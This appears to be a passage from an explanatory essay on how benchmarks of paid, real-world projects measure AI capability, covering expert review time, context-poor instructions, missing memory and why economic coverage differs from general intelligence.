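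The need to check a model's work also limits its effect. On the tasks that Patwardhan and colleagues timed, an expert needed 404 minutes to do the work and 109 minutes to review a model's version. If the expert reviews the model's attempt and redoes the task whenever it isn't good enough, the average time is

model's time + 109 + (1 − w) × 404 minutes,

where w is the chance that the attempt is good enough. GPT-5 took four or five minutes and had a w of 0.39, so the expert worked only 1.12 times as fast as without it. Even with a perfect model, the expert would be only about 3.6 times as fast, as long as every piece of work still needed a full review. A company could therefore see modest gains from a model that does the work as well as its staff.

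Patwardhan and colleagues also tried shorter instructions that didn't say where in the files to find the data or how to approach the problem. GPT-5 did worse with less context, although it still had the files. This looks like a missing ability, but it's hard to be sure because nobody gave human experts the same short instructions, and they might have done worse too.

METR compares models with new employees or remote contractors, who know little about the organisation they work for. Any outsider would face this obstacle on the first day, but after three months a good employee has learned which colleague to ask and which old spreadsheet not to trust. A model that still has to be told these things lacks an ability, probably long-term memory, for which *A Definition of AGI* gave GPT-5 a score of zero. Written notes could partly make up for this.

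The gap between performance on academic tests and performance on finished projects is good evidence that the tests miss important abilities. A gap between project performance and economic effects is much weaker evidence, because price, regulation and the time needed to check its work can keep a capable system out of use.

### Why economic coverage is not general intelligence

Even a model that completed every project on these benchmarks might not be generally intelligent. The jobs in an economy depend on what people will pay for. If wages in one occupation doubled, GDPval's method might add that occupation to the test and drop another, and a model's score could change even though the model hadn't. Kan and colleagues think it is a mistake to choose fields by their share of GDP, and they leave out government and real estate because they expect AI to earn less there. Choosing fields by expected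 earnings may be a sensible way to predict revenue, but it has no connection with any theory of intelligence.

Mazeika and colleagues point out that their index compares a system with a whole market of specialists, whereas *A Definition of AGI* compares it with one well-educated person. Few people could compose music, design a building and animate an advertisement well enough to be paid for all three. A single freelancer given all 240 projects might complete only a small fraction of them. A model that completes 41% therefore probably has a wider range of saleable skills than almost anyone, though the freelancer might be far better at learning a new trade.

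Mazeika and colleagues still see a connection between automating jobs and general intelligence. They argue that an AI that could do all current remote work "without overfitting" would probably have many of the general skills that people have, and could do new jobs as they appeared. The electronic calculator, in contrast, replaced people whose job was to do sums but couldn't do the jobs they moved on to.

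The weak point in this argument is the condition about overfitting. A company could train a model separately for each of hundreds of occupations, like the router with a thousand specialists, and cover most of the economy without making the model better at learning a new occupation. Researchers could check this by giving the model and experienced freelancers the same short introduction to a kind of work that arose after the model's training ended, then comparing how many projects each needs before clients accept the results.
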